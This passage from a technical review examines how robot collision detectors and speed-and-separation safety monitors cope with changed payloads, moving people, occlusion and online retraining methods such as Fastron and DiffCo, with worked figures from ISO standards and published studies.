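Payload identification reduced the error at joints 2, 3 and 5 but increased it at the other three. Online retraining reduced the error at every joint except 1 and 4. Shan and Pham explain that four seconds of movement covers only a small part of the joint space, so a correction can fit that part and fail elsewhere. Preparing networks in advance avoids this problem, but it took 34.5 hours of recorded movement on one robot. This approach is also limited to slow motion, because the training loads did not vary inertia systematically.

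These figures are errors in predicted current. Shan and Pham do not report how often the arm would have raised a false alarm or missed a collision, so the experiment shows that an unknown load disturbs a learned detector, but not how dangerous that disturbance is.

A detector can also correct itself continuously by treating any slowly changing part of the residual as load. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) does this with a conventional model of a walking robot and its arm. Its collision estimates remained robust when the robot carried an unmodelled load. Across 416 collision experiments, the method had a 99% success rate, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

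However, the method is designed only for contact forces that rise quickly. It estimates the slow part with a cut-off frequency of 0.5 Hz. If the filter is first-order, this estimate would include about 63% of a steady push within a third of a second. A robot that slowly squeezed someone against a table might therefore not trigger an alarm.

Raising the threshold is simpler, but it makes the detector miss weaker contacts. *CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off while robots pushed stacks of books. The study changed the range of motion used to set the threshold, not the load. With a threshold set from contact-free runs of the same pushing motion, one learned detector caught 22.2% of pushes against the lightest stack and all of those against the heaviest. Including more varied motions raised the threshold to about 2.5 times that value, and the detector missed every push.

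Their own detector, CoPRE, performed almost the same with both thresholds, catching 74.8% of pushes with the first and 74.1% with the second. It gives less weight to joints with noisy readings. It also predicts torque from slightly older measurements, so a new contact is less likely to distort the prediction. But CoPRE is still sensitive to the false-alarm limit. On a second robot, Zhu and colleagues reduced the share of contact-free time that the detector could spend in alarm during calibration from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of pushes it caught fell from 82.2% to 58.5%.

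An engineer could set a separate threshold for each known load, so that the arm does not have to use the heaviest part's threshold when its gripper is empty. Zhu and colleagues have not tested CoPRE with a changed payload.

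## People and other moving bodies in the cell

Unlike a moved clamp, a person can keep moving while the arm is in motion. During a half-second movement, the arm can hit a hand that wasn't in its path when the movement began.

When people or other bodies move in the cell, the scene is a function of time, E(t). The output of a model f(q) depends only on the robot's configuration q, so it doesn't change when a person moves. Even a geometric checker with a perfect scan can give an outdated answer. If the arm needs a time τ to react and stop, the monitor must determine at time t whether the robot could touch anything up to time t + τ. This requires current sensing, a known reaction and stopping time, and an allowance for where the person could be by then.

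Suppose an arm takes 0.25 seconds to react and stop, and travels 10 cm in that time. A fixture 30 cm away is safe. A hand that starts 30 cm away and approaches at 2 m/s could cover 50 cm before the arm stops, so it would hit the moving arm.

### The protective separation distance

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that the gap between them never falls below a protective separation distance, S, while the robot is moving. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, give the formula as

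S = v_r t_r + b + v_h(t_r + t_s) + C + z_r + z_s

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- t_r is the reaction time, before the robot starts to brake.
- t_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill.
- b is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a body part can reach into the monitored space before the sensor detects it.
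- z_r and z_s are the uncertainties in the robot's position and the person's measured position.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the original formulas are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for robot cells. ISO labels this annex normative, which means it is part of the standard's requirements.

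Another standard, ISO 13855, covers the placement of safeguards such as light curtains. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the 2024 formula for the safeguard's distance, which multiplies an approach speed by the total response time, adds allowances for reach and other factors, and sets a minimum of 10 cm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the approach speeds as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. ISO (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling from the standard's scope, so a distance based on these speeds may not protect a worker who trips towards the robot.

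*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a worked example with a UR5 arm. The robot approaches at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15 seconds. The intrusion distance is 8 cm, and each uncertainty is 2 cm. If the arm decelerates at a constant rate, it travels about 2.3 cm while stopping. The example uses an assumed maximum speed of 0.8 m/s for the person because the workspace is small. The table compares this speed with the standard walking speed.

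| Part of the distance | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, v_h(t_r + t_s) | 18.4 cm | 36.8 cm |
| Robot's movement before braking, v_r t_r | 2.4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Robot's movement while braking, b | 2.3 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Intrusion distance, C | 8.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Position uncertainties, z_r + z_s | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Total, S | 35.1 cm | 53.5 cm |

The person's own movement is the largest part in both cases. A slow sensor can matter more than a slightly inaccurate collision model, because a person walks 2.4 cm during every extra 15 milliseconds of delay, about as much as PI-UDF's average error near contact.

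The required distance also changes as equipment ages or carries different loads. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which it starts at about 1.90 m. Weaker braking adds 70 cm, an extra 60 milliseconds of reaction time adds 15.6 cm, and greater sensing uncertainty adds 10 cm. This raises the required distance to about 2.86 m, so a person standing 2 m away, who was just far enough before, is now 86 cm too close.

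A robot can slow down gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot's speed falls linearly from its nominal value when a person is at the outer edge of the warning field to zero when they reach the edge of the protective field. If these edges are 1.5 m and 0.5 m from the robot, it moves at half its nominal speed when a person is 1 m away.

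*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead predicts the gap throughout the robot's reaction and braking and uses the smallest value. This may occur before the robot stops, for example if the person is already moving away. The prediction assumes the person's acceleration stays constant for this short time and relies on C to cover jerky movements.

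### A second arm as the moving obstacle

A controller that predicts where a moving body will go might avoid it earlier. Cai and Liu tried this with two Panda arms. One arm followed a script, while a controller moved the other towards a target and aimed to keep it at least 10 cm from the first. The controller replanned the second arm's motion every 100 milliseconds, using clearances from PI-UDF. It treated the 10 cm margin as a soft target and weighed it against other goals.

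In one configuration, the controller treated the scripted arm as fixed in its current pose throughout each plan. In the other two, it received that arm's future poses from the script. Cai and Liu later used an exact checker to calculate the true clearances from the logged joint angles.

| Treatment of the scripted arm | Minimum clearance, PI-UDF | Minimum clearance, exact checker | Exact readings below 10 cm |
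|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 9.16 cm | 9.68 cm | 1 |
| Future poses supplied | 12.22 cm | 13.93 cm | 0 |
| Future poses supplied, and the avoiding arm could switch targets | 14.09 cm | 15.91 cm | 0 |

The frozen configuration briefly broke the margin by about 3 mm, but the arms did not collide. Freezing might cause trouble because a body moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm between plans. Cai and Liu say the comparison was not controlled, because the runs also differed in how they handled targets and in execution details. Prediction may therefore not account for all of the extra 4.25 cm of clearance.

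Predicting a person's movement would be much harder. The controller knew the scripted arm's position from its joint sensors, and the "prediction" was that arm's actual plan. Neither would be available for a person. PI-UDF also has no learned model of the human body's shape.

### A neural monitor on a motor production line

Kim and colleagues tested a learned monitor among workers at a Neuromeka factory in Pohang, South Korea. Their robot had two six-joint arms, one with a gripper and the other with a soldering iron. It inserted three cables into each electric motor and soldered them in place. No fence separated the robot from the workers, who came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts or collect finished motors. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, not counting three temporary stoppages.

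The monitor updates 10 times a second:

1. A 3D laser scanner at one corner of the workstation measures points on the surfaces it can see.
2. Software divides the space into 5 cm cells and labels each occupied cell as robot, tool or obstacle, using boxes that roughly cover the robot and tool.
3. A neural network takes the labelled cells and the robot's joint angles, and estimates the probability that an outside object occupies each cell. A cell counts as occupied if this probability exceeds 0.5.
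4. If more than 0.1% of the stop zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the surrounding slow-down zone passes 0.1%, the robot slows to 70% of its nominal speed.

The stop zone covers the robot's active workspace, and the slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 0.3 m in 0.19 seconds, so the monitor may update only once or twice while the person is in the narrowest part of the slow-down zone.

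With the published settings, the stop zone measures 0.9 by 1.65 by 0.75 m and contains about 8,900 cells. At the 0.1% threshold, the robot stops when about nine cells are occupied, a volume of 1.1 litres. A hand 18 cm long, 9 cm wide and 3 cm thick has the volume of about four cells. Whether a hand alone would stop the robot depends on how the network treats partly filled cells. The robot would probably already have slowed down, because the worker's body would be in the outer zone.

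Kim and colleagues trained the network in a simulation of the cell, using randomly moving boxes to represent workers and other obstacles. Each box was 30 to 50 cm long and 3 to 35 cm in its other two dimensions. They used no scans of real people in training.

A network trained only in simulation tended to detect obstacles in empty space, partly because the simulation left out cables, tubing and motors in the gripper. Kim and colleagues therefore added more than seven minutes of real scans, recorded while the robot worked with nobody nearby, and labelled them all as free of outside obstacles. Each training batch was half simulated and half real.

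This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but because every real scan in the training data was labelled "no obstacle", the network might learn to associate the look of real scans with empty space. The monitor did slow and stop the robot for workers during the factory run, so it could detect people in at least some real scans.

### What the factory run measured

Kim and colleagues do not report how often the monitor missed a person. Their supplementary note on the monitor covers lost production time, the energy of a possible impact, and an alternative stop zone that changes size.

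To estimate lost time, the researchers recorded laser scans and robot movements during the production of 10 motors with workers present, then replayed the recording with different safety rules. The learned monitor added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 20 cm of the table. But a monitor that missed half of the workers' visits would also save time. The researchers could have counted misses in the same recording by marking when workers were in the stop zone.

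The run was also too short to provide strong evidence. With a visit every 12 to 15 minutes, workers would have approached about 21 to 26 times. Even if the monitor detected every visit and the visits were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still be 11% to 13%.

The impact analysis gives a peak energy of 0.295 joules for a robot in slow-down mode. This is below the limits used for the hand (0.49 joules), lower arm (1.30) and chest (1.60), but above the limit for the face (0.11). Kim and colleagues consider head contact unlikely because the arms work 0.9 to 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down could still put their head at that height. Kim and colleagues estimate that slowing the robot to 43% of nominal speed instead of 70% would meet the face limit.

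These figures apply only if the monitor has already slowed the robot. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the same movement at full speed would have about 0.60 joules, above the limit for the hand. The analysis covers only blunt contact, not burns from the hot soldering iron that one arm carries.

The alternative stop zone surrounds each robot link with a sphere whose radius is the protective separation distance. It added 11% to production time. With the listed values, the radius is 48.6 cm for a stationary link and grows by 1 cm for every 0.1 m/s of its speed. The calculation assumes the robot stops within 10 milliseconds of starting to brake. If it took 150 milliseconds, as in the UR5 example, the radius would have to be at least 28 cm larger.

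Kim and colleagues call the monitor a "research prototype rather than a certified industrial safety system" and say that certification would require more rigorous validation. The robot had a contact detector as a backup.

### Occlusion, clothing and a changed background

A monitor with a perfect collision model will still fail if its sensors miss the person. This commonly happens when a machine, a stack of parts or the robot itself blocks the sensor's view. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested its model on blocked views without training it on them. The model was 77.1% accurate with the worker's face hidden, 43.2% with the upper body hidden and 30.0% with the whole body hidden. The model appears to recognise what a worker is doing, which is harder than detecting that someone is there, so these figures don't measure how often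 a person detector would miss someone.

People's clothing and body shape can also differ from the training data. *HABIT* (2026) tested learned robot controllers with people whose clothing and silhouettes were unfamiliar, and performance fell only modestly. The study suggests that varying the people and their clothing during data collection helped. In tests of other changes, two collisions occurred, both when two people moved at the same time, whereas the training data had always paired one person with one robot. These tests measured the robot's behaviour rather than its ability to detect people, but they suggest that an unfamiliar number of people can also cause problems.

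Another approach is to flag unfamiliar images before using them. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* describes a system that does this when estimating a person's pose. Its detector separated familiar images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve 0.998), but a worker crouching in unfamiliar overalls would be much harder to tell apart from the training data. In tests with a real Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it. The system's median prediction time was 66 milliseconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 10.5 cm.

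A system built to detect people can still assume that the rest of the cell stays the same. *Robot collision avoidance using an environment model for capacitive sensors* (Hoffmann, Schierl and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot arm fitted with sensors that respond to nearby conductive objects, including people and metal fixtures. To distinguish people from fixtures, the robot first moved through the empty cell and recorded the expected reading e(q) for each configuration q. During operation, the system used |s − e(q)|, where s is the current reading, to estimate a person's distance. It could detect obstacles up to about 35 cm away.

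Hoffmann and colleagues found that a static obstacle adds a constant voltage to the reading. Suppose the expected reading at one pose is 4 volts, including 1 volt from a metal fixture. Someone then removes the fixture, and a worker's hand comes close enough to add 1 volt. The reading still matches the expected 4 volts, so the system does not detect the worker. Adding a fixture would instead cause a false alarm.

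Kim and colleagues trained their network on a computer model and real scans of one cell, so it could have a similar weakness. They do not report tests with a rearranged background. New equipment could also block their single scanner's view.

None of these studies measures how often an industrial person detector misses a worker after a change in clothing, posture or background. To find out, testers could have workers enter a cell crouching, carrying boxes, in different clothes or partly hidden by equipment, and count how often the monitor fails to respond. Each condition would need about 300 independent entries without a miss to bound the miss rate at 1%.

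### People who adapt to the robot

Workers change their behaviour as they learn how a robot usually moves. They may start a task early because they expect the arm to move away, or take a shorter route because the robot has always stopped in time. A monitor calibrated on their earlier behaviour can then become unreliable even if the sensors and fixtures stay the same.

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *RECOLL Final Report* (2020) describes workers using a cell without fences. They loaded and unloaded machine parts with a large Fanuc arm, and a laser scanner normally stopped the robot if anyone came within 0.5 m. Cameras tracked the workers and robot through 30 runs of two tasks. In four runs, workers were unusually often close to the robot in places where the task plan did not expect them:

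- In one run, a worker accidentally confirmed an action before doing it, so the robot started too early.
- In two runs, a worker began the next action while the robot was still moving.
- In one run, a worker left the shared area by an unexpected route.

Conservative safety rules contributed to the danger. Harmless entries into the cell often put the robot into an error state, and the most dangerous situations occurred during or after these errors. A false alarm can therefore cause danger as well as delay if it leads someone to approach a stopped robot that is still holding a load.

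Changing the robot's program can also change how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who might cross in front of a slow car but not one that is speeding up. If people's behavior changes, data collected under the old program is no longer exchangeable with data from the new one, so an ordinary conformal guarantee fails.

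Their solution is to change the program in steps and enlarge the safety margin at each step:

new margin = r + βΔ

Here r is the margin calculated from people's movements under the current program, Δ is the largest change in the robot's commands, and β is the most a person's path can shift per unit of that change. If r is 30 cm and the new program could shift the person's path by up to 10 cm, the new margin is 40 cm. After running the new program, engineers collect new data and recalculate r, which may let them reduce the margin.

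The formula requires about 600 recorded runs at each step for engineers to be 95% confident that the margin covers at least 95% of new runs. Collecting them would take 120 to 150 hours at the rate of worker visits in Kim and colleagues' factory.

Choosing β for a factory worker would also be difficult. The method assumes that a small change in the robot's commands causes a correspondingly small change in the person's movement. But if the arm pauses half a second longer than usual, a waiting worker may decide it has finished and step forward. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated the method with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter, but not in a work cell.

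The same problem arises when engineers use workers' movements to redesign safety zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* tracks where people stand, combines their positions into a heat map and proposes new zones. But where people stand may depend on the existing zones. Workers who kept back to avoid stopping the robot may come closer once the stop zone shrinks, so engineers would need to record their movements again after the change.

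## Updating a collision model while the scene changes

Retraining can correct a collision model after the scene changes. If retraining takes only a fraction of a second, the robot's software can repeat it continuously while obstacles move. Das and Yip designed Fastron to retrain in a loop alongside the robot's other programs, which always use the latest finished version of the model.

### One cycle of Fastron

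Fastron predicts a collision when f(q) = Σ αᵢ k(qᵢ, q) is positive. Most training configurations end up with a weight αᵢ of zero, so the model can discard them. The remaining ones are the support points. The similarity k between two configurations is

k(q, q′) = 1 / (1 + γ‖q − q′‖²/2)²

Here ‖q − q′‖ is the distance between the configurations after each joint's range is rescaled to [−1, 1]. A larger γ makes similarity fall faster with distance.

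Each cycle has five steps:

1. The software takes a snapshot of the obstacles' current shapes and positions.
2. A geometric checker uses the snapshot to label every support point from the last cycle, along with a batch of new configurations.
3. The program corrects the weights until the model agrees with these labels or reaches a limit on the number of corrections.
4. It removes support points that the model no longer needs.
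5. It picks new configurations for the next cycle, some near the support points and some at random.

In the third step, the program finds the configuration whose score is farthest on the wrong side of zero and changes its weight by

Δαᵢ = bᵢyᵢ − f(qᵢ)

The label yᵢ is +1 for a collision and −1 for a free configuration. The factor bᵢ is β for colliding configurations and 1 for free ones. Because every configuration has a similarity of 1 to itself, this correction changes the score of configuration i to exactly bᵢyᵢ. Setting β above 1 biases the model against false-safe errors.

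If a moved clamp now blocks a support point whose score is −1, an update with β = 1 raises the point's weight by 2 and its score to +1. With β = 500, the weight rises by 501. The score of another configuration with a similarity of 0.1 to that point then rises by 50.1 instead of 0.2, enough to turn a score of −1 into a predicted collision. If that configuration is actually free, a later correction will lower its score if it is in the training set, but otherwise the false alarm may remain. The bias therefore has the effect of enlarging obstacles. Das and Yip found that raising β caught more collisions but also caused more false alarms, and that further increases had less effect once β was large.

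A support point is redundant if yᵢ(f(qᵢ) − αᵢ) > 0, which means the other support points would still classify it correctly if it were removed. Removing redundant points matters when obstacles move, because support points left over from the old boundary slow down every later prediction.

### Tests on a seven-joint arm

Das and Yip simulated the right arm of a Baxter robot with boxes moving within its reach. In one version, FCL labelled the configurations and supplied the reference answers. In the other, a faster GJK checker, which treated each link as a cylinder, labelled them. Each update added 500 new configurations. The "direct check" column shows how long the geometric checker takes to answer one query.

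| Moving joints | Boxes | Labels from | Support points | Model query | Direct check | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | FCL | 639 | 2.1 µs | 29.2 µs | 42.0 ms |
| 4 | 1 | Cylinders | 558 | 1.9 µs | 9.1 µs | 15.8 ms |
| 7 | 1 | FCL | 1,306 | 5.5 µs | 29.3 µs | 74.7 ms |
| 7 | 1 | Cylinders | 1,151 | 4.9 µs | 9.6 µs | 32.6 ms |
| 7 | 3 | FCL | 1,638 | 6.7 µs | 29.1 µs | 89.2 ms |
| 7 | 3 | Cylinders | 1,583 | 6.6 µs | 15.3 µs | 56.3 ms |

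Labelling takes up much of each update. With seven joints and one box, FCL labels about 1,806 configurations, which takes about 53 of the update's 75 milliseconds. The cylinder checker takes only about 16 milliseconds for its labelling.

The faster labels made the model miss more collisions. Das and Yip think the cylinder checker misses some collisions that a more precise checker would detect, so the model learns to label those configurations as free. They plot the true-positive rates in a bar chart but don't state the values. Even with FCL labels, the seven-joint model caught slightly fewer collisions than the cylinder checker did alone.

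The 2017 version of Fastron has published figures for a similar arm. It kept a fixed set of configurations and rechecked only some of them at each update. Das and colleagues tested it on a simulated seven-joint PR2 arm with one moving obstacle. These results are for rechecking 10% of the set, with labels from FCL:

| Stored configurations | Collisions missed | Free configurations rejected | Update |
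|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 36.0% | 2.7 ms |
| 4,000 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 29.1 ms |
| 8,000 | 9.8% | 8.5% | 116.5 ms |

With few stored configurations, the model pads obstacles heavily, so it misses few collisions but rejects many collision-free configurations. With more stored configurations, it pads them less. The update times seem to exclude at least some of the labelling, because 100 FCL checks at the speed the paper reports would take about 3.3 milliseconds, longer than the whole update in the first row.

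With 4,000 stored configurations, rechecking 50% of them instead of 10% increased missed collisions from 3.9% to 5.3% and reduced false alarms from 18.4% to 15.6%. Outdated "collision" labels may have acted as an extra safety margin that rechecking removed.

### When updating saves time

Each Fastron query on the seven-joint Baxter arm takes about 24 microseconds less than an FCL query. An update takes 74.7 milliseconds, so the model saves computing time only if other programs query it more than about 3,100 times between updates.

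A motion planner can use a learned model to find a path and a geometric checker to verify it. In Das and Yip's tests with one box and seven moving joints, planning with the learned model Fastron was up to four times as fast as planning with a geometric checker. FCL, a geometric checker, then verified each finished path, and the planner repaired any part that collided.

A safety monitor may query the model far less often. If it checks the arm's current pose 1,000 times a second, it makes about 75 queries during an update. FCL could answer all of them in 2.2 milliseconds, without the model's errors. The learned model would save computing time only if the monitor checked more than about 42 poses every millisecond, for example by looking ahead along the planned path.

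### The labeller must already know about the change

The geometric checker needs a correct snapshot of the obstacles and the correct shape of the robot. In Das and Yip's simulation, the software had the exact position of every box. In a real cell, someone has to enter the new layout or a sensor has to measure it.

Suppose a cleaner knocks a clamp out of place, and the checker still uses the old drawing. The checker gives every support point the same label as before, so there is nothing for the update to correct, however many times it runs. The software would show an up-to-date model with no training errors, although the arm could now hit the clamp.

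The same thing happens if the gripper picks up a long part that nobody has added to the robot's geometry. Updating can correct a collision model only after the software receives information about a change, because the update itself doesn't detect changes.

### How old the model is when the robot uses it

Even a perfect snapshot is out of date by the time training finishes. If training takes 75 milliseconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 12 cm in that time. The robot then uses the model until the next one is ready. With back-to-back updates, the model's snapshot is about 150 milliseconds old just before the model is replaced, and the person may have moved 24 cm. Sensing adds to this delay.

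This delay belongs in the reaction time when engineers calculate the protective separation distance. In the earlier UR5 example, the required distance was 53.5 cm for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.3 m/s. An extra 150 milliseconds of reaction time would increase that distance to 82 cm.

An average update time isn't enough for this calculation, because some updates take longer. The average of 74.7 milliseconds had a standard deviation of 15.7 milliseconds, and Das and Yip don't give a maximum.

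They did allow for delay in a simulation of robotic surgery, in which an autonomous arm had to avoid two arms representing a surgeon's instruments. They trained the model with an enlarged version of the autonomous arm so that it would respond earlier. Such padding works if it is at least as large as the distance an obstacle can travel while a snapshot is in use. For a person moving at 1.6 m/s and this update time, the padding must be at least 24 cm around the whole arm, which would rule out much close work.

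Delay matters less for fixtures. If workers stop the robot, move a clamp and enter its new position, the program can run as many updates as it needs before the arm starts again.

### The odds of finding a new obstacle

A correct snapshot still leaves the program to find out which configurations the new obstacle blocks. Suppose the obstacle blocks 0.1% of configuration space, far from any old boundary. The chance that at least one of 500 uniform random samples lands in the blocked region is

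1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

There is therefore a 61% chance that none of the new samples in the update shows the obstacle. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance that at least one shows it. At 500 samples per update, that takes six updates, or about 0.45 seconds, in which a person could walk 72 cm.

One hit may not be enough, because a single clamp can block several separate patches of configuration space. If the 0.1% is split into eight equal patches, each patch has about a 6% chance of being hit in one update. Hitting all eight with 95% probability takes about 40,000 samples, or six seconds of updates. That delay is acceptable if the robot is stopped, but far too long if the robot is moving and someone has just walked up to it.

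These figures leave out two things that help. The checker also relabels the old support points, some of which may lie in the newly blocked region, especially if an obstacle has moved only a little. The padding from β may also cover part of the region before any sample reaches it.

Fastron may also draw fewer uniform random samples than the calculation assumes. It first draws up to κ samples near each support point, then fills the rest of the 500 with uniform random samples. With 1,306 support points, even κ = 1 calls for more than 500 samples, so the published procedure would stop after the first 500 support points, leaving the other 806 without a nearby sample and drawing no uniform samples. The four-joint model, with 639 support points, has the same problem. Das and Yip don't state which κ they used.

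However, the "nearby" samples can be far away. They follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2γ) in each joint. For the seven-joint arm, γ was 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 28° for a joint with a range of 180°. Samples spread this widely can reveal some obstacles away from the old boundary, but they do not cover the space evenly, so the 39% no longer applies.

An engineer can avoid the problem by reserving part of the budget for uniform samples. Fastron's successor, DiffCo, sets the two numbers separately.

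### Earlier methods

Before Fastron, researchers had tried several other ways to learn configuration space. Das and Yip describe one that uses a support vector machine, a model that places a boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. It learns whether two specific objects touch from their relative position. Moving either object changes only the input, but every pair of objects needs its own model, trained in advance, so there is no model for a box that nobody expected.

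Das and Yip also trained two kinds of support vector machine on a four-joint arm in a fixed scene. Training took 76 seconds for one and 194 seconds for the other, compared with 0.7 seconds for Fastron. Their implementations of the two support vector machines were too slow to keep up with moving obstacles.

Another method uses Gaussian mixtures, which represent the free and colliding regions as collections of overlapping blobs. It can update the blobs when an obstacle moves into a planned path. But the number of blobs is fixed, so the model may fit irregular regions badly. Das and colleagues add that moving a blob towards a newly labelled configuration does not guarantee that the model will classify that configuration correctly. Fastron's correction guarantees the correct classification immediately afterwards, although later corrections can undo it.

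A third method stores labelled configurations and gives each query the label of its nearest neighbours. Its developers suggested dividing the workspace into cells and rechecking only the configurations involving cells where something has moved. According to Das and colleagues, the developers had not tried this in a changing scene.

### DiffCo

A planner can use Fastron's score to check whether a configuration collides, but the score is a poor guide to which way the arm should move to get clear. *DiffCo* (Zhi, Das and Yip, 2021) fits a second function to the support points. Its slope usually points away from obstacles, so a program can improve a path by repeatedly adjusting the joint angles in that direction. The function compares the positions of several points on the arm instead of joint angles. It can also give separate scores for different kinds of obstacle, so a planner can keep the arm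 farther from a person than from a table.

DiffCo updates in the same way as Fastron, using a geometric checker to label old support points, samples near them and uniform samples. In a simulated test with a moving obstacle, the first training took 2.4 seconds and each later update took 0.27 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 43 cm during one such update. Planning a new path took another 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 72 seconds when the planner used FCL.

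That is a large gain for planning, but it is too slow to protect someone who walks into the cell. Zhi and colleagues identify geometric labelling as the main bottleneck in online updates. They warn that the model can fail to track a fast obstacle if the samples near the support points are too tightly clustered.

The DiffCo score is also hard to use as a safety margin. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) points out that it is a class score rather than a distance. An engineer can require a score well below zero, but that score doesn't give the clearance in centimetres.

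### Updating from live cameras

Cai, Saraiva and colleagues used a modified DiffCo on two real Franka arms carrying an object together (*MPC-based Coarse-to-Fine Motion Planning for Robotic Object Transportation in Cluttered Environments*, 2025). A fixed camera and a camera mounted on an arm supplied the snapshot. Software removed the points belonging to the robots, grouped the remaining points into simple solid shapes and marked the space hidden behind those shapes.

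Cai and colleagues found that the original updating method often failed in their system. Weights grew until they approached the largest numbers the computer could store, and the updates stalled. The causes they mention include noise, sample counts and kernel settings.

Weights can grow large when two very similar configurations have opposite labels. If their similarity is 0.99, correcting one almost always makes the model misclassify the other again. With β = 1, Fastron's rule needs about 70 corrections to separate them, and the two weights reach about +50 and −50. Noisy camera data can easily produce such pairs by shifting an obstacle's apparent edge.

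A stalled update is dangerous for a monitor because the old model still returns a result for every query. The monitor should therefore record when each snapshot was taken and stop the arm if the model becomes too old.

Cai and colleagues solved the problem by resetting the weights at the start of each cycle. They also trained separate models for different groups of links and removed support points that were too similar to one another. They took new samples mostly from around the arms' past trajectories, because two arms holding the same object can reach only a small part of their joint configuration space. This could leave the model with too little data when the arms have to make an unusual movement to avoid someone.

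They tested that situation with a tennis ball in place of a person. The arms moved away from the ball and could resume their task after it left. The measured distance to the ball jumped whenever the ball left the cameras' view. The paper gives neither update times nor a rate of missed collisions, so it shows that updating from cameras can work but not how reliably.

### Splitting up configuration space

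Another way to speed up a model is to divide configuration space and train a small model for each part. *Configuration Space Decomposition for Scalable Proxy Collision Checking* (Verghese, Das and colleagues, 2022) grouped configurations by the positions of four points on a Baxter arm. Its system, D-Fastron, trained 12 models in parallel. For each query, D-Fastron finds the group with the nearest centre and uses only that group's model.

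This roughly halved query times, but it had a mixed effect on updates:

| Moving obstacles | One model: query | 12 models: query | One model: update | 12 models: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4 µs | 2.7 µs | 8.1 ms | 13.1 ms |
| 4 | 6.8 µs | 2.8 µs | 19.3 ms | 18.2 ms |
| 5 | 8.0 µs | 3.6 µs | 29.8 ms | 21.2 ms |

With three obstacles, the 12 models took longer to update than the single model. With five, the single model had become more complicated and the 12 models updated faster. The single model here also compared points on the arm instead of joint angles, so its times cannot be compared directly with those in Das and Yip's tests.

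Verghese and colleagues found that the two versions differed by no more than one percentage point in accuracy and in the share of collisions caught. They report these figures by number of obstacles and give no separate results for moving obstacles. D-Fastron still relies on a geometric checker for its labels. For a monitor, saving a few microseconds per query helps little if each update takes 20 milliseconds.

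An earlier method by Han and colleagues used a series of models, each covering more of the arm's joints than the last. According to Verghese and colleagues, that work did not report training times, so its suitability for a changing cell is unknown.

### Neural maps that forget, or remember too much

Neural distance fields can also be learned continually, but they map the scene instead of configuration space. Given a point in the cell, the network predicts the distance to the nearest surface. *iSDF* (2022) is an early system that learns such a map in real time from a moving camera. Collision software can use the map to look up the clearance at points along the robot, so a neural map could supply the snapshot that Fastron's labeller requires.

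A network trained only on its latest images can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When the camera turns from a shelf to a table, training on the table changes weights that also represent the shelf. One remedy is replay, which stores old images and keeps training on them. Another is regularisation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier images.

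Replay and regularisation can both fail when objects move. In *TACO*, Zhou, Zhao and Mehr (2026) moved a yellow stool across a room while a robot mapped the room. A system with replay showed the stool in both places, because its old images still contained the stool at its first position. A system with regularisation couldn't change its weights enough and produced torn, distorted surfaces.

The torn surfaces are the more worrying failure for a safety monitor, because a hole in a surface could let the arm move into a real object. A ghost at the stool's old position causes false alarms, but the map also contains the stool at its new position.

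TACO keeps a copy of the network's previous weights instead of old images. It pulls each weight towards an average of its old and new values, giving more influence to whichever value has had the greater effect on the predicted images. Weights that had little effect before can change freely.

In simulated rooms where furniture moved, TACO placed a reconstructed surface within 5 cm of 74.4% of the true surface points, compared with 71.4% for regularisation. About a quarter of the points still had no reconstructed surface that close, which is far too many for a map used to protect people. Zhou and colleagues report that TACO used less than half the memory of full replay, but they don't give update times.

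Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping more than one old copy of the model. In one test room, a standard accuracy score fell from 93.7% with one copy to 87.6% with four. They suggest this happened because older copies hold outdated geometry. But that room came from a dataset of static scenes, so something else must explain at least part of the drop. Perhaps the older copies were less accurate because they were saved when the robot had seen less of the room.

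Fastron largely avoids ghost obstacles because it relabels its stored configurations in every cycle. It can do this because a geometric checker can label any configuration at any time, whereas a camera can't retake an old picture. The 2017 version rechecked only part of its set, so it could retain outdated labels.

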